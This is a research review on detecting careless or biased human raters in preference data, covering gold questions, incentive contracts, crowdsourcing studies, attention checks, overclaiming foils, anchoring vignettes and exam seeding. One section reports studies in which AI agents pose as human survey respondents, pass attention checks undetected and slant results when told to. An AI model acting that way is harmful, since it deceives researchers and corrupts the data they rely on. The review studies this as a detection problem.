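Pooling gold answers across raters makes it possible to measure the average bias with far fewer answers from each rater. Suppose 300 raters with similar biases of about 1 each answer one congruent and one incongruent pair with a gap of 1. The organiser can learn almost nothing about any one rater from two answers, but the 600 pooled answers give the average bias with a standard error of about 0.11, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.8 and 1.2. Measuring a single rater's bias that precisely would take 600 answers from that rater.

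The organiser should use many different gold pairs for this. If everyone answers the same two pairs, anything unusual about them affects all 300 raters alike, so adding raters does not average it out.

### Paying for effort

Paid raters may adjust how carefully they work to the checks they expect, whereas the analysis so far has assumed that raters behave the same way whatever the organiser does. Liu, Cai and colleagues use a principal–agent model to study this response. It is the standard economic model of hiring someone whose effort the employer cannot see.

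The company first announces the pay. The rater then chooses how much effort to put in, weighing the money against the trouble of working carefully. The company sees only the answers to *n* golden questions, which it uses to estimate the rater's effort. It pays a fixed base, plus a bonus if the estimate is high enough. Liu, Cai and colleagues compare the company's result with an ideal case in which it could see the rater's effort and base the pay on it directly.

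The company does worse than in the ideal case mainly because a hard-working rater can miss the bonus through bad luck. Raters in the model dislike risk, so the company has to pay them extra to accept it. More golden questions make the test more reliable and reduce this cost.

If effort were fixed, the cost would fall exponentially with the number of golden questions. For a rater who reads 90% of the comparisons carefully, when the pass mark corresponds to 80%, doubling the number of golden questions roughly squares the chance of failing, for example from 1% to 0.01%.

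But a rater who knows the test is this reliable can save effort by reading only 85% of the comparisons and still be almost certain to earn the bonus. With more golden questions, even 82% becomes safe. As the test improves, the rater's effort moves closer to the pass mark, so some risk of failing remains. The company can raise the pass mark to keep effort at the level it wants, but the rater will still work only slightly harder than the test requires. The cost therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). Increasing the number of golden questions from 100 to 10,000 reduces it by a factor of about 14.

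*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the incentive to work harder as a bell-shaped curve centred near the pass mark. A little more effort greatly improves the chance of a bonus for a rater near the pass mark but hardly changes it for one far above. More golden questions make the curve taller and narrower. The rater settles just above the pass mark, where the gain from working slightly harder just offsets the extra effort. The exponential rate returns if raters can choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, because they can't reduce their effort slightly.

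A linear contract pays in proportion to the share of golden questions answered correctly, with no pass mark. One unlucky answer then costs the rater a little money instead of the whole bonus. The company's cost falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of golden questions, and Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no contract can make it fall faster in this model. According to Liu, Cai and colleagues, however, a linear contract gives the company less control over the rater's effort, whereas a pass mark can keep that effort close to a target.

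Both papers are about detecting low effort, so Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend golden questions with very certain answers, and they used such questions in an experiment with paid raters. Ordinary comparisons are often too close to reveal low effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal test would need to inspect 100 to 500 comparisons per rater to detect it reliably. They propose showing raters some comparisons twice and checking whether the answers match. This needs no gold answers, but a biased rater does well on it. In the Bradley–Terry model, an unbiased rater shown a pair of equally good responses twice gives the same answer 50% of the time, while a rater with a length bias of 1 does so 61% of the time.

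### Shortcuts and sincere bias

Raters who make little effort may report an easily judged feature instead of guessing. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) discusses these "cheap signals", on which raters may agree more than they would after careful work. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) models raters who can report such a signal instead of making an effort. It finds that spot checks against known answers need less gold when the organiser does not also pay raters for agreeing with each other.

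Length is an obvious shortcut, because a rater can see which response is longer without reading either. A bonus can discourage raters from using it, but only if the shorter response is correct in enough of the gold pairs. If the longer response is correct in eight of ten gold pairs and the pass mark is eight, a rater who always picks the longer response earns the bonus every time.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse the same problem when raters take a different shortcut, copying an AI assistant's answer. Checking that answer helps only when the assistant is wrong. If the company pays a fixed amount per correct answer, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the assistant's error rate. When that rate falls from 10% to 1%, the minimum rises tenfold. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment rule based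 only on accuracy, including one that uses ordinary gold questions, eventually becomes too expensive as the assistant improves.

Their solution is to mix in "sentinel" tasks, where the company knows the right answer and makes the assistant give a wrong one, and to pay a bonus for correcting it. The reward for effort then depends on the bonus and the share of sentinel tasks, however accurate the assistant is elsewhere. Incongruent gold pairs could do the same for length bias, since the longer response in these pairs is the wrong choice.

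All this works on raters who use length to save effort. A rater who reads both responses carefully and sincerely thinks the longer one is better has no effort to add. In the model of Liu, Cai and colleagues, pay can change only effort, and more effort always makes the right answer more likely. That assumption about effort can be false when the bias is sincere. The rater described earlier, with a length bias of 1.5, picks the better response only 38% of the time when the shorter one is better by 1. If effort makes votes follow the rater's own opinion more closely, halving this rater's effort raises the figure to 44%, and a bonus that raises effort would make the votes on such pairs worse.

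To cover this rater, the model would also need to include the choice between following a personal preference and following the company's standard. A bonus might encourage the rater to follow the standard, but only if they know what it is and how their own judgments differ from it. They can't learn either from a pass or fail on a set of golden questions.

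## Crowdsourcing studies: gold questions in labelling tasks

Early crowdsourcing studies used gold questions to score workers without telling them how they had done. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) describes two such studies, by Snow and colleagues (2008) and Ipeirotis and colleagues (2010). Both hid questions with known answers in the work and later used the responses to estimate each worker's error rate. Ipeirotis and colleagues also weighted workers' votes by these error rates, which raised accuracy from 95% to 99.8% in a task that used film ratings.

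CrowdFlower, a company that ran labelling jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, used gold questions to check workers in real time. Workers first had to pass a training round of gold questions, then answered more of them during the job. When they got one wrong, they saw the right answer and the reason for it. Workers with low accuracy got a warning and then lost access to the job. Le and colleagues, most of whom worked at CrowdFlower, designed the system so that honest workers who had misunderstood the task could learn from the explanations, while people clicking quickly for money would keep failing.

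In 2018, Jin and colleagues described filtering workers in this way as the main quality control method on crowdsourcing platforms. It is expensive because other workers have to redo everything a rejected worker did, and the gold items also cost money. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) points out that experts usually have to supply the answers, and that a small set gives inaccurate estimates of workers' reliability.

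Gold questions are still often used to check attention. For the *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), annotators labelled the emotion in recorded speech. Each set of tasks included two gold clips, chosen by studio directors, whose emotion any attentive listener should recognise. Each set also repeated one clip to check consistency. These checks can catch annotators who aren't listening, but not those who tend to hear anger in ambiguous voices.

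### How the mix of gold answers changes later labels

Le and colleagues suspected that workers also learn from gold questions which answers to expect. To test this, they had workers label products returned by an online retailer's search engine as "Matching", "Not Matching", "Off Topic" or "Spam". For example, an iPhone case returned for the search "iphone" is "Not Matching" because the shopper most likely wants a phone.

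In the ordinary work, 83% of products were Not Matching. The researchers randomly split the workers into five groups that got the same instructions and pay but different gold questions.

| Share of gold answers that were "Not Matching" | Workers who passed training | Average accuracy on ordinary work | Share of Not Matching products labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 19 | 69% | 70% |
| 23% | 18 | 71% | 71% |
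| 47% | 25 | 75% | 77% |
| 56% | 37 | 76% | 80% |
| 84% | 17 | 79% | 83% |

Workers used the label "Not Matching" more often when it was the right answer to more of the gold questions. The published averages imply that the first group gave it to roughly 64% of all products and the last group to roughly 75%. This improved accuracy only because most of the products were Not Matching. Even so, the average worker in every group scored below the 83% accuracy that labelling every product Not Matching would have achieved.

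Majority votes were most accurate, at 87.7%, in the group whose gold was split almost evenly between Matching and Not Matching, compared with 85% in the group whose gold resembled the real mix. Le and colleagues therefore recommend an even mix of gold answers. The groups were small, so this difference is weak evidence, but the steady change in individual workers' labels across all five groups is more convincing.

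Gold pairs could teach raters to prefer longer responses in the same way. If the longer response is right in most pairs and raters see the answers, a conscientious rater may reasonably conclude that the organiser wants long responses. Since all raters learn from the same pairs, the whole pool would acquire this bias. Using equal numbers of pairs where the longer response is right and pairs where the shorter one is right should prevent this.

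### Gold aimed at particular mistakes

Gold questions can reveal a specific mistake only if some of them give workers a chance to make it. In 2011, Oleson and colleagues proposed "programmatic gold", which builds such questions automatically. The organiser looks for errors that workers often make. A program then alters items with known answers so that a worker who makes one of these errors will get the new item wrong. In the product search task, for instance, a program could replace phones with phone cases to catch workers who accept anything that mentions the right brand.

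Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, report that this approach can supply more gold per question without raising costs. It would also work for testing length bias. An organiser could take gold pairs with short wrong answers and have a program pad those answers, making the pairs incongruent. But the organiser has to suspect a bias before building items to test for it, and has to make sure the padding doesn't improve the wrong answer.

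CrowdFlower's platform later became Figure Eight and now belongs to Appen, which supplies AI training data. Appen calls gold items "test questions" and describes them as the platform's most important quality control. The platform still uses an entry quiz, hidden test questions and explanations of wrong answers, and it removes anyone whose accuracy falls below a threshold that the organiser sets.

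Appen advises organisers to balance the answers, with about half "Yes" and half "No" for a yes-or-no question. In a preference task, the equivalent is to make the first response right about half the time. This does not balance length, since the longer response could still be right in every pair.

Appen also suggests skipping items that are too subjective or difficult to make good test questions. This is sensible for catching careless workers, but it leaves mostly easy items, on which a moderate bias hardly shows. Hettiachchi and colleagues instead recommend that gold items represent the whole dataset, including edge cases and ambiguous items. An organiser who wants to catch both careless and biased raters probably needs some easy gold items and some ambiguous ones.

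Appen also suggests that organisers who can't find enough items with a particular answer can make test questions from "high confidence" rows in a similar job. This is riskier for detecting bias, because confidence on the platform reflects how much workers agreed, and the test questions would carry over any bias those workers shared.

### Showing workers their mistakes

Hettiachchi and colleagues use the term "visible gold" for gold questions that give workers feedback as soon as they answer. They compared it with several other ways of improving quality in a task where workers drew a box around every face in a photograph. The task used 140 photographs, each with one to 14 faces.

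Each face's score was the area where the worker's box and the correct box overlapped, divided by the total area the two boxes covered. A perfect box scored 100% and a missed face scored 0%. With ordinary pay and no visible gold, the average score was 73.7%, and it fell as the number of faces rose.

The researchers expected that matching pay to effort, or dividing the work into smaller pieces, would help. Neither did.

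| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pay, no visible gold | 73.7% |
| Pay set in advance by the number of faces | 69.1% |
| Low base pay plus a bonus for each correct face | 59.5% |
| Small tasks, with faces first located by other workers | 71.7% |
| Small tasks, with faces located from the answer key | 67.5% |
| Several workers adding to the same photograph in turn | 55.6% |
| Visible gold at the start only | 75.5% |
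| Visible gold in one of every five tasks | 75.5% |
| Visible gold often at first, then occasionally | 75.7% |
| Visible gold in one of every five tasks, with a bonus instead of a warning | 74.7% |
| Improved visible gold | 79.3% |

The bonus for each correct face may have failed because workers didn't trust that they would receive it. Hettiachchi and colleagues suspect that some workers in the turn-taking method misunderstood the task and marked photographs as finished too early.

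The simpler forms of visible gold raised accuracy by up to 2 percentage points. All except the bonus version came with a warning that poor work could exclude workers from future tasks. Using a warning or a bonus made no significant difference.

The improved version raised accuracy by 5.6 points over ordinary pay. Gold questions were frequent at first and then less so, but workers who failed one got another immediately. Workers who failed three in a row and had a low average lost access. The others could earn bonuses at two levels of accuracy, and a banner showed them their current score. Because these changes were introduced together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from feedback. Some of the gain may have come from weaker workers leaving, since many people stopped after a few tasks in the visible gold conditions.

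Quality declined over the course of the job when workers saw gold questions only at the start or not at all, but stayed steady when they saw them throughout. This is good evidence that an entry quiz is not enough, even for workers who pass it honestly.

Visible gold could in principle help a rater who sincerely prefers long responses, because the organiser can use it to explain why they consider a shorter one better. The face experiment didn't test this. Its workers already agreed on what a face was, and most of the improvement came on photographs with many faces, where extra effort helps. A rater who disagrees with the standard might learn to apply it, or follow it only on items that look like gold.

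Workers can come to recognise gold questions when organisers reuse a small set, so organisers need to replace them regularly.

### When workers' opinions affect their labels

Studies of political statements address the problem of a careful but biased rater more directly. In *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019) asked whether workers could keep their opinions out of their labels, and found that workers were more likely to call a statement neutral, rather than opinionated, if they agreed with it.

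The same researchers had proposed a way to measure this in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*. Their design covers ten controversial topics, such as abortion and capital punishment, with two opinionated statements on each side of each topic. Workers read guidelines and examples, then label every statement "biased" or "neutral". Afterwards they give their own opinion on each topic.

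This works much like a set of congruent and incongruent gold pairs. All the statements are opinionated, so workers are more likely to mislabel the ones they agree with and to correctly label the ones they disagree with.

Gemalmaz and Yin (2021), in *Accounting for Confirmation Bias in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, used a similar method. They asked workers to label 12 statements about gun control as fact or opinion, whether or not they agreed with them. For example, "Easy usage of the guns increases firearm related deaths" counted as an opinion that supports the liberal side. As an attention check, one extra question told workers which answer to select, and the analysis covered the 110 workers who passed it.

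Each worker got a bias score based on the direction of their mistakes. Calling liberal opinions facts, or conservative facts opinions, raised the score, and the opposite mistakes lowered it. If workers favoured their own side, more conservative workers should have had lower scores. Across all 12 statements, the correlation between conservatism and the score was only −0.09, which could easily be due to chance. The correlation was stronger when Gemalmaz and Yin kept only the statements that workers most often got wrong.

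| Statements included | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| Five hardest | −0.22 | 0.02 |
| Four hardest | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Three hardest | −0.26 | 0.007 |
| Two hardest | −0.24 | 0.01 |
| Hardest | −0.19 | 0.04 |

These correlations are weak and depend on a handful of statements about one topic, but they fit the theoretical prediction that bias shows mainly on hard items. They also suggest that people can pass an instructed check and still let their opinions affect their work.

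The score cannot measure bias that all workers share. Before combining the four types of mistake, Gemalmaz and Yin subtracted the average error rate for each type. The average bias score is therefore zero whatever the workers are like, and a pool in which everyone favoured liberal statements equally would appear unbiased. An organiser interested in shared bias should use the original error rates, calculated from the known answers.

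Gemalmaz and Yin also built a method that estimates the right labels from the votes while allowing for each worker's political bias. It was nearly always more accurate than seven existing methods on the real data. In simulations, its advantage was largest when workers' political values were spread out or polarised, but it did no better than the best existing methods when most workers had similar values. Correcting for bias after the fact therefore works best when workers' biases differ, unlike in a pool where everyone likes long responses.

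Some researchers have tried more directly to change the workers themselves. According to Gemalmaz and Yin, Hube and colleagues reduced bias by making workers aware of it, but another team found that letting workers with different views discuss the same task did not help. The first result is encouraging because raters with a length bias may not know they have one.

### Counterfactual queries

Gold questions need a right answer, which many subjective tasks don't have. *Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) proposes comparing a worker's answers with each other instead. The worker judges an item and later a copy with one attribute changed. If that attribute should make no difference, the two answers should match.

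In an example from Ghai and colleagues, workers read a description of a convicted person and rate the chance of another crime within two years on a scale from 1 to 5. One description is of a Black man aged 44 with a burglary charge and three earlier convictions. A second description has the same charge and record, but the man is white. To keep workers from noticing the repetition, Ghai and colleagues also change his name, make him a year younger and place the two descriptions far apart.

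The worker's bias score is the mean absolute difference between the two ratings over *n* such pairs:

bias score = (1/*n*) × Σ |rating of original − rating of copy|

A score of 0 is supposed to mean that the worker is unbiased. The organiser could discard workers with high scores or give their labels less weight. The method needs no gold answers, so it avoids the biases of the experts who would write them. It can also reveal a bias that every worker shares, because it compares each worker with a fixed standard (that race should not affect the rating) rather than with other workers.

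Taking the absolute value, however, counts random inconsistency as bias. The table shows the average score for four hypothetical workers, along with a signed score that subtracts the rating of the white man from the rating of the Black man.

| Worker | Absolute score | Signed score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent and unbiased | 0 | 0 |
| Always rates the Black man one point higher | 1 | 1 |
| Picks a rating at random | 1.6 | 0 |
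| Always picks 3 | 0 | 0 |

The random clicker looks more biased on the absolute score than the worker who really is biased. A signed score fixes this on average, but it is reliable only over many pairs. Over 25 pairs, the random clicker's signed score would usually fall between −0.8 and 0.8. Neither score identifies the worker who always picks 3, so the organiser still needs ordinary gold questions to detect careless work.

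Ghai and colleagues present no data and leave testing to future work. *Demographic Biases of Crowd Workers in Key Opinion Leaders Finding* (2021) adapts the idea to identifying influential people and also leaves testing for later. Ghai's dissertation, *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), repeats the same proposal. The case for counterfactual queries therefore still rests mainly on reasoning rather than evidence from tests.

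To apply the method to length, an organiser could show a rater two responses, then show them again later with padding added to one. The organiser would first have to decide that the padding adds nothing to quality, which is harder to settle than whether race should affect a risk rating. Suppose the two responses start out equally good and equally long. Adding padding to one raises the chance that a rater with a length bias of 1 picks it from 50% to 73%, while the chance for an unbiased rater stays at 50%. The signed difference is 23 percentage points for the biased rater and zero for the unbiased one. The absolute score is the same for both, because each changes their answer in half of the cases.

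## Survey and examination research: attention checks, foils, vignettes and seeded scripts

Survey researchers and exam boards dealt with unreliable judges long before anyone collected preference data. Some people answer without reading, while others read carefully but consistently err in one direction, for example by claiming knowledge they lack or marking every essay harshly. To detect inattention, researchers use items that any reader would answer the same way. Detecting a consistent bias requires comparing how one person answers items that differ in a known way.

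### Instructed checks and bogus items

SIOP's *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a white paper for workplace psychologists, estimates that 5% to 15% of survey responses are notably careless. Far more people may be careless for only part of a survey.

*Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009) introduced the best-known instructed check. Their version looks like an ordinary question with a list of sports to choose from, but the text above the list tells readers to ignore it and click on the title. When students with no particular interest in psychology took a similar check on paper, 29% failed, compared with 14% when a supervisor was present. This fits the idea that the check measures effort.

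In the main experiment, 213 students said how much they would pay for a can of soda on a beach. Half read that it came from a fancy resort and half from a run-down grocery store. People usually offer more for the resort's soda, but the versions differ by only a few words, which a careless reader can miss. The 54% who later passed the check offered an average of $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's. Those who failed offered slightly less for the resort's soda, and their answers varied so much that the effect disappeared in the full sample.

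The check therefore picked out people who had been careless elsewhere in the survey. Those who failed also finished sooner and contradicted themselves more on a personality scale, although they reported being as motivated as everyone else. However, the difference between the two groups' responses to the soda question was not itself statistically significant, which weakens the evidence.

A second experiment put the check at the start and made people repeat it until they passed. Of 144 students, 50 failed at first, and 35 of those passed on the second try. Once they had passed, the 50 behaved like everyone else, offering $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's. This suggests they had been inattentive rather than having unusual opinions about soda. A retry would not correct a rater who prefers long responses, because that rater had already read the text.

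The early check may also have made everyone more careful. Hauser and Schwarz (2015), in *It's a Trap!*, found that people did better on trick reasoning questions if they had just answered an instructional manipulation check. Raters may therefore do better work near obvious checks than elsewhere.

Bogus items, also called infrequency items, are statements that almost nobody could truthfully agree with. *Identifying Careless Responses in Survey Data* (Meade and Craig, 2012) gives the example "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". Bogus items are easier to pass than hidden instructions. In a behavioural health survey of US soldiers, only 4.5% gave a wrong answer to either of two bogus items.

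Curran and Hauser (2019) had people think aloud while they answered attention checks with a supposedly impossible answer, and some gave valid reasons for choosing it. How often this happened varied a lot from item to item. People who write gold pairs could use the same method, since a rater's explanation of a "wrong" choice may reveal a fault in the pair.

### One check or several

Respondents' attention varies during a task, so passing one check is weak evidence that they paid attention to the rest. If a respondent reads 80% of the questions and guesses on the others, and each check has five possible answers, they will pass one check 84% of the time and four in a row about half the time. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014), in *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?*, recommend measuring attention with several checks for this reason.

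They also found that passing was related to politically relevant characteristics, so dropping everyone who fails can make a sample less representative. They suggest reporting results at different levels of attention instead. Oppenheimer and colleagues found no reliable differences by age or sex, but all their participants were from one university. In the survey of soldiers, the odds of failing a bogus item were more than 2.5 times as high for Black respondents as for white ones, after adjustment for other characteristics.

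In preference data, excluding raters who fail attention checks could change the pool's average bias, but probably only modestly. Suppose half the raters have a length bias of 0.5 and half have a bias of 1.5, so the average is 1. If 40% of the less biased half and 10% of the more biased half fail the check, the average among those who remain is 1.1. Even when failure rates differ by a factor of four, attention checks make little difference to the shared bias in either direction.

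Leaving careless people in the sample also causes problems, because they can create false correlations as well as noise. Take two unrelated questions about rare symptoms, answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Careful people average 1.5 on each, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the 10% who click at random average 3. Across the whole sample, the two answers have a correlation of 0.32, because the random clickers score higher on both. Carelessness can therefore look like a real trait, so researchers who want to measure bias need to check for inattention too.

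### AI systems pass attention checks

An instructed check shows that a person or a program processed the text, and AI systems do this well. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a survey-taking system on OpenAI's o4-mini model and gave it 20 standard attention checks 300 times each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, all on the same two checks. It never agreed with an impossible claim, such as having visited the moon.

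In a separate experiment, Westwood told the system to favour one party. The share of its simulated voters who preferred the Republican candidate for 2028 rose from 38% to 97% with a pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1% with a pro-Democratic one. Their stated party membership hardly changed. The system is an extreme version of the careful but biased rater, because the same ability to follow instructions lets it pass attention checks and be partisan when told to.

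In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents, Westwood found that adding between 10 and 52 one-sided responses would have changed which candidate was ahead. The same number of random responses would mostly have cancelled out.

How often AI systems take real surveys is disputed. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing a quality check is much easier than maintaining a credible account on a panel that tracks its members over time. They also object that Westwood withheld the code. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes another analysis, which concludes that AI systems are not yet taking real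 surveys. Two Prolific employees co-wrote that analysis, though an outside researcher on survey integrity called it "rigorous".

The best evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave 12 possible tests for AI to 211 people in person and to several AI agents. Five tests separated the two groups well, but the attention check did not. Zhang and colleagues then used those five on seven online platforms.

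| Source of responses | Share failing at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Some of the people who failed may have pasted in text or looked up answers, so these figures are not exact counts of AI agents. Flagged respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical than other respondents did. Removing them lowered the average rating on Mechanical Turk from 2.33 to 1.22, which no longer differed significantly from the average among people tested in person.

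Researchers still use attention checks to guard against AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had seen answers they believed AI had written. Of the 31 in that group who had taken precautions, 19 had used attention checks. In preference work, a rater who hands comparisons to a chatbot would pass such a check and submit the chatbot's preferences. If many raters used the same chatbot, its preferences would become a shared bias.

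### Passing the check but misjudging the work

AI systems that work openly as judges raise the separate question of whether passing a check indicates anything about the quality of their judgments. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) tested this on short AI-written highlights of hotel descriptions. Judges had to mark any words in the highlights that contradicted the description, took it out of context or had no support in it.

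Each of 124 crowdworkers judged eight ordinary highlights and two attention checks. One check contained praise for a Dubai hotel's views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed, despite being offered a bonus worth more than half their basic pay for passing. Two AI models, Gemma3 and o3-mini, passed.

But although o3-mini caught the Hudson River in Dubai, it missed most of the errors in the ordinary highlights. The few it marked were real. Gemma3 came closest to the workers' mix of error types, but it too was less likely than the workers to mark claims that the description didn't support. GPT-4o, by contrast, marked far too many errors, often for nonsensical reasons.

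However, the workers are a poor standard for judging the models. Experts from the hotel search company Trivago checked 60 of the workers' markings, and in 32 of them the marked text contained no error. Gemma3 marked 178 errors, while each of the two sets of workers marked about 320, and Gemma3's lower total could be more accurate. The evidence that o3-mini marks too few errors is stronger, because Schmidtová and colleagues describe its under-marking as severe. To measure leniency properly, an organiser would need control items with subtle errors, obvious errors and no errors.

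### Overclaiming and invented foils

Psychologists can measure people's knowledge and their tendency to exaggerate it at the same time. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) ask people how familiar they are with a long list of names, events and other things. One item in five is a foil, which the researchers invented. Claiming to know a real item counts as a hit, and claiming to know a foil counts as a false alarm.

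The number of hits alone is ambiguous, because a person can get many hits by knowing a lot or by claiming to know everything. False alarms resolve this. Paulhus and colleagues use standard formulas from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. In log-odds, the two scores are:

knowledge = ½ × (log-odds of a hit − log-odds of a false alarm)

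tendency to claim = ½ × (log-odds of a hit + log-odds of a false alarm)

Four invented respondents each see 40 real things and 10 foils. Claiming a real thing or rejecting a foil counts as correct, and the total is the number of correct answers.

| Respondent | Hits | False alarms | Total correct | Knowledge | Tendency to claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 30 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 78% | 1.65 | −0.55 |
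| Omar | 36 of 40 | 5 of 10 | 82% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Priya | 20 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 58% | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| Random clicker | 20 of 40 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Omar gets the highest total even though Nora knows more, because saying yes earns credit on four out of five items. Priya knows as much as Omar but gets a much lower total because she is cautious. For a rater who favors long responses, congruent pairs work like the real things on the list and incongruent pairs work like the foils.

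Paulhus and colleagues found that the tendency to claim knowledge correlated with other measures of self-enhancement and was independent of cognitive ability. It remained a valid measure even when they warned people that some items were foils. This is encouraging for measuring bias in raters who know about the checks, though a warning may affect exaggerating one's knowledge and preferring longer text differently.

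Critics have questioned what the false alarms mean. Ludeke and Makransky (2016), in *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire Measure Overclaiming?*, found that scores in a large community sample did not agree with other measures of exaggeration as expected. Carelessness is one possible reason. The random clicker above has as many false alarms as Omar, so a researcher who looked only at foils would confuse the two. Their knowledge scores differ, which is a reason to analyse hits and false alarms together and to include a separate attention check.

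A false alarm can also be a sincere mistake. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, found that people who thought they knew a lot about personal finance were more likely to claim knowledge of invented terms such as "pre-rated stocks". In another experiment, an easy geography quiz made people feel more expert, and they then claimed to know more places that don't exist. The technique still measures how much people overclaim, but it doesn't show whether they are boasting or mistaken. This distinction matters less for preference data, because a sincere length bias does as much damage as a deliberate one.

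Foils can also reveal a bias that a whole group shares, because nobody can know an invented thing, so researchers don't have to assume that the average respondent is honest. Jerrim, Parker and Shure (2019), in *Bullshitters. Who Are They and What Do We Know about Their Lives?*, used three invented mathematical ideas, such as "declarative fraction", from a survey of 15-year-olds. Among about 40,000 pupils in nine English-speaking countries, they found more overclaiming by boys than girls, and more in the United States and Canada than in the other seven.

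The method is imprecise when there are few foils. With only 10, one more false alarm would raise Nora's tendency to claim from −0.55 to −0.14. The method is better suited to comparing groups, or people who answer many foils, than to judging one person on a short list.

### Anchoring vignettes

Foils don't help when people use a rating scale differently, as when one person calls their health "good" and another calls the same health "fair". King, Murray and colleagues dealt with this in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004) by having everyone rate themselves and the same short descriptions of imaginary people, called anchoring vignettes.

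Suppose two people rate how well they can move around, from 1 (very badly) to 5 (very well). They also rate Tom, who gets tired after one flight of stairs, and Ruth, who cannot leave home without help.

| Respondent | Own mobility | Tom | Ruth | Own position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | 3 | 2 | 1 | Above Tom |
| Hugo | 4 | 5 | 3 | Between Ruth and Tom |

Hugo's raw self-rating is higher than Greta's, but she puts herself above Tom and he puts himself below Tom, so she probably moves better and just uses lower numbers. The researcher replaces each self-rating with a position relative to the vignettes. Two vignettes give five positions: below Ruth, level with Ruth, between the two, level with Tom and above Tom. In general, *J* vignettes in a clear order give 2*J* + 1 positions.

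King and colleagues applied the method to how much say people felt they had in government. Chinese respondents rated their say higher than Mexican respondents did, although Mexico had competitive national elections and China did not. But many Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of a vignette character who could not vote and suffered in silence. When King and colleagues adjusted for the vignette ratings, Mexico ranked above China.

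The method assumes that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same situation, and that each person uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. In *Slipping Anchor?*, Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011) tested both assumptions with data on the thinking and physical abilities of older people in England. They rejected both, although with a less demanding test they did not reject consistent use of the scale for thinking ability.

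Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues (2011) had better results in *Validating the Use of Anchoring Vignettes for the Correction of Response Scale Differences in Subjective Questions*. Students in Ireland reported how much they drank and judged whether their drinking was a problem. Correcting those judgments with vignettes brought them closer to the reported amounts. The method can evidently work even if its assumptions are not exactly true, but researchers need an objective measure to know whether it has worked in a particular case.

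When raters score responses one at a time, organisers could give them all the same few fixed responses, or vignettes, to see who scores harshly. In pairwise comparisons, harshness mostly cancels out because a harsh rater marks down both responses, but a preference for length still affects the result when the responses differ in length. To detect that preference, the vignettes would have to include matched pairs, with long and short versions of the same quality.

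### Seeded scripts in exam marking

Exam marking is closer to preference work, because markers spend all day judging the quality of long pieces of writing. Exam boards in England send scanned answers to examiners' screens and mix in seeds, which are answers that senior examiners have already marked. The examiner cannot tell which answers are seeds. If an examiner's marks on the seeds are too far from the agreed marks, the board can stop the examiner, give advice and have someone else re-mark the affected work.

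*Marking Consistency Metrics* (2018), by England's exam regulator Ofqual, uses data from seeds to estimate how often candidates receive the "definitive" grade, the one that senior examiners' marks would produce. The estimates were 96% for mathematics, 56% for history and 52% for combined English language and literature. Ofqual does not treat every difference as a mistake, because two good examiners may reasonably disagree about an essay. The figures show that a control item with one right answer is much harder to write for an essay than for a calculation, but they don't measure how much of the disagreement comes from examiners' preferences for particular features.

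Seeds are well suited to detecting severity (a tendency to give low marks to everything) and leniency (the opposite). They can also detect drift, a change over time. Congdon and McQueen (2000), in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, studied 16 markers who judged writing by 8,285 schoolchildren over seven days. At the end, the markers judged the first day's work again. Ten of the 16 had become significantly more or less severe, so an entry test on the first day would no longer have described most of them accurately by the last.

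Congdon and McQueen used a statistical model that gives each marker a severity score. In its basic form, with *k* as a point on the marking scale, it is:

log-odds of giving *k* rather than *k* − 1 = quality of the writing − severity of the marker − difficulty of reaching *k*

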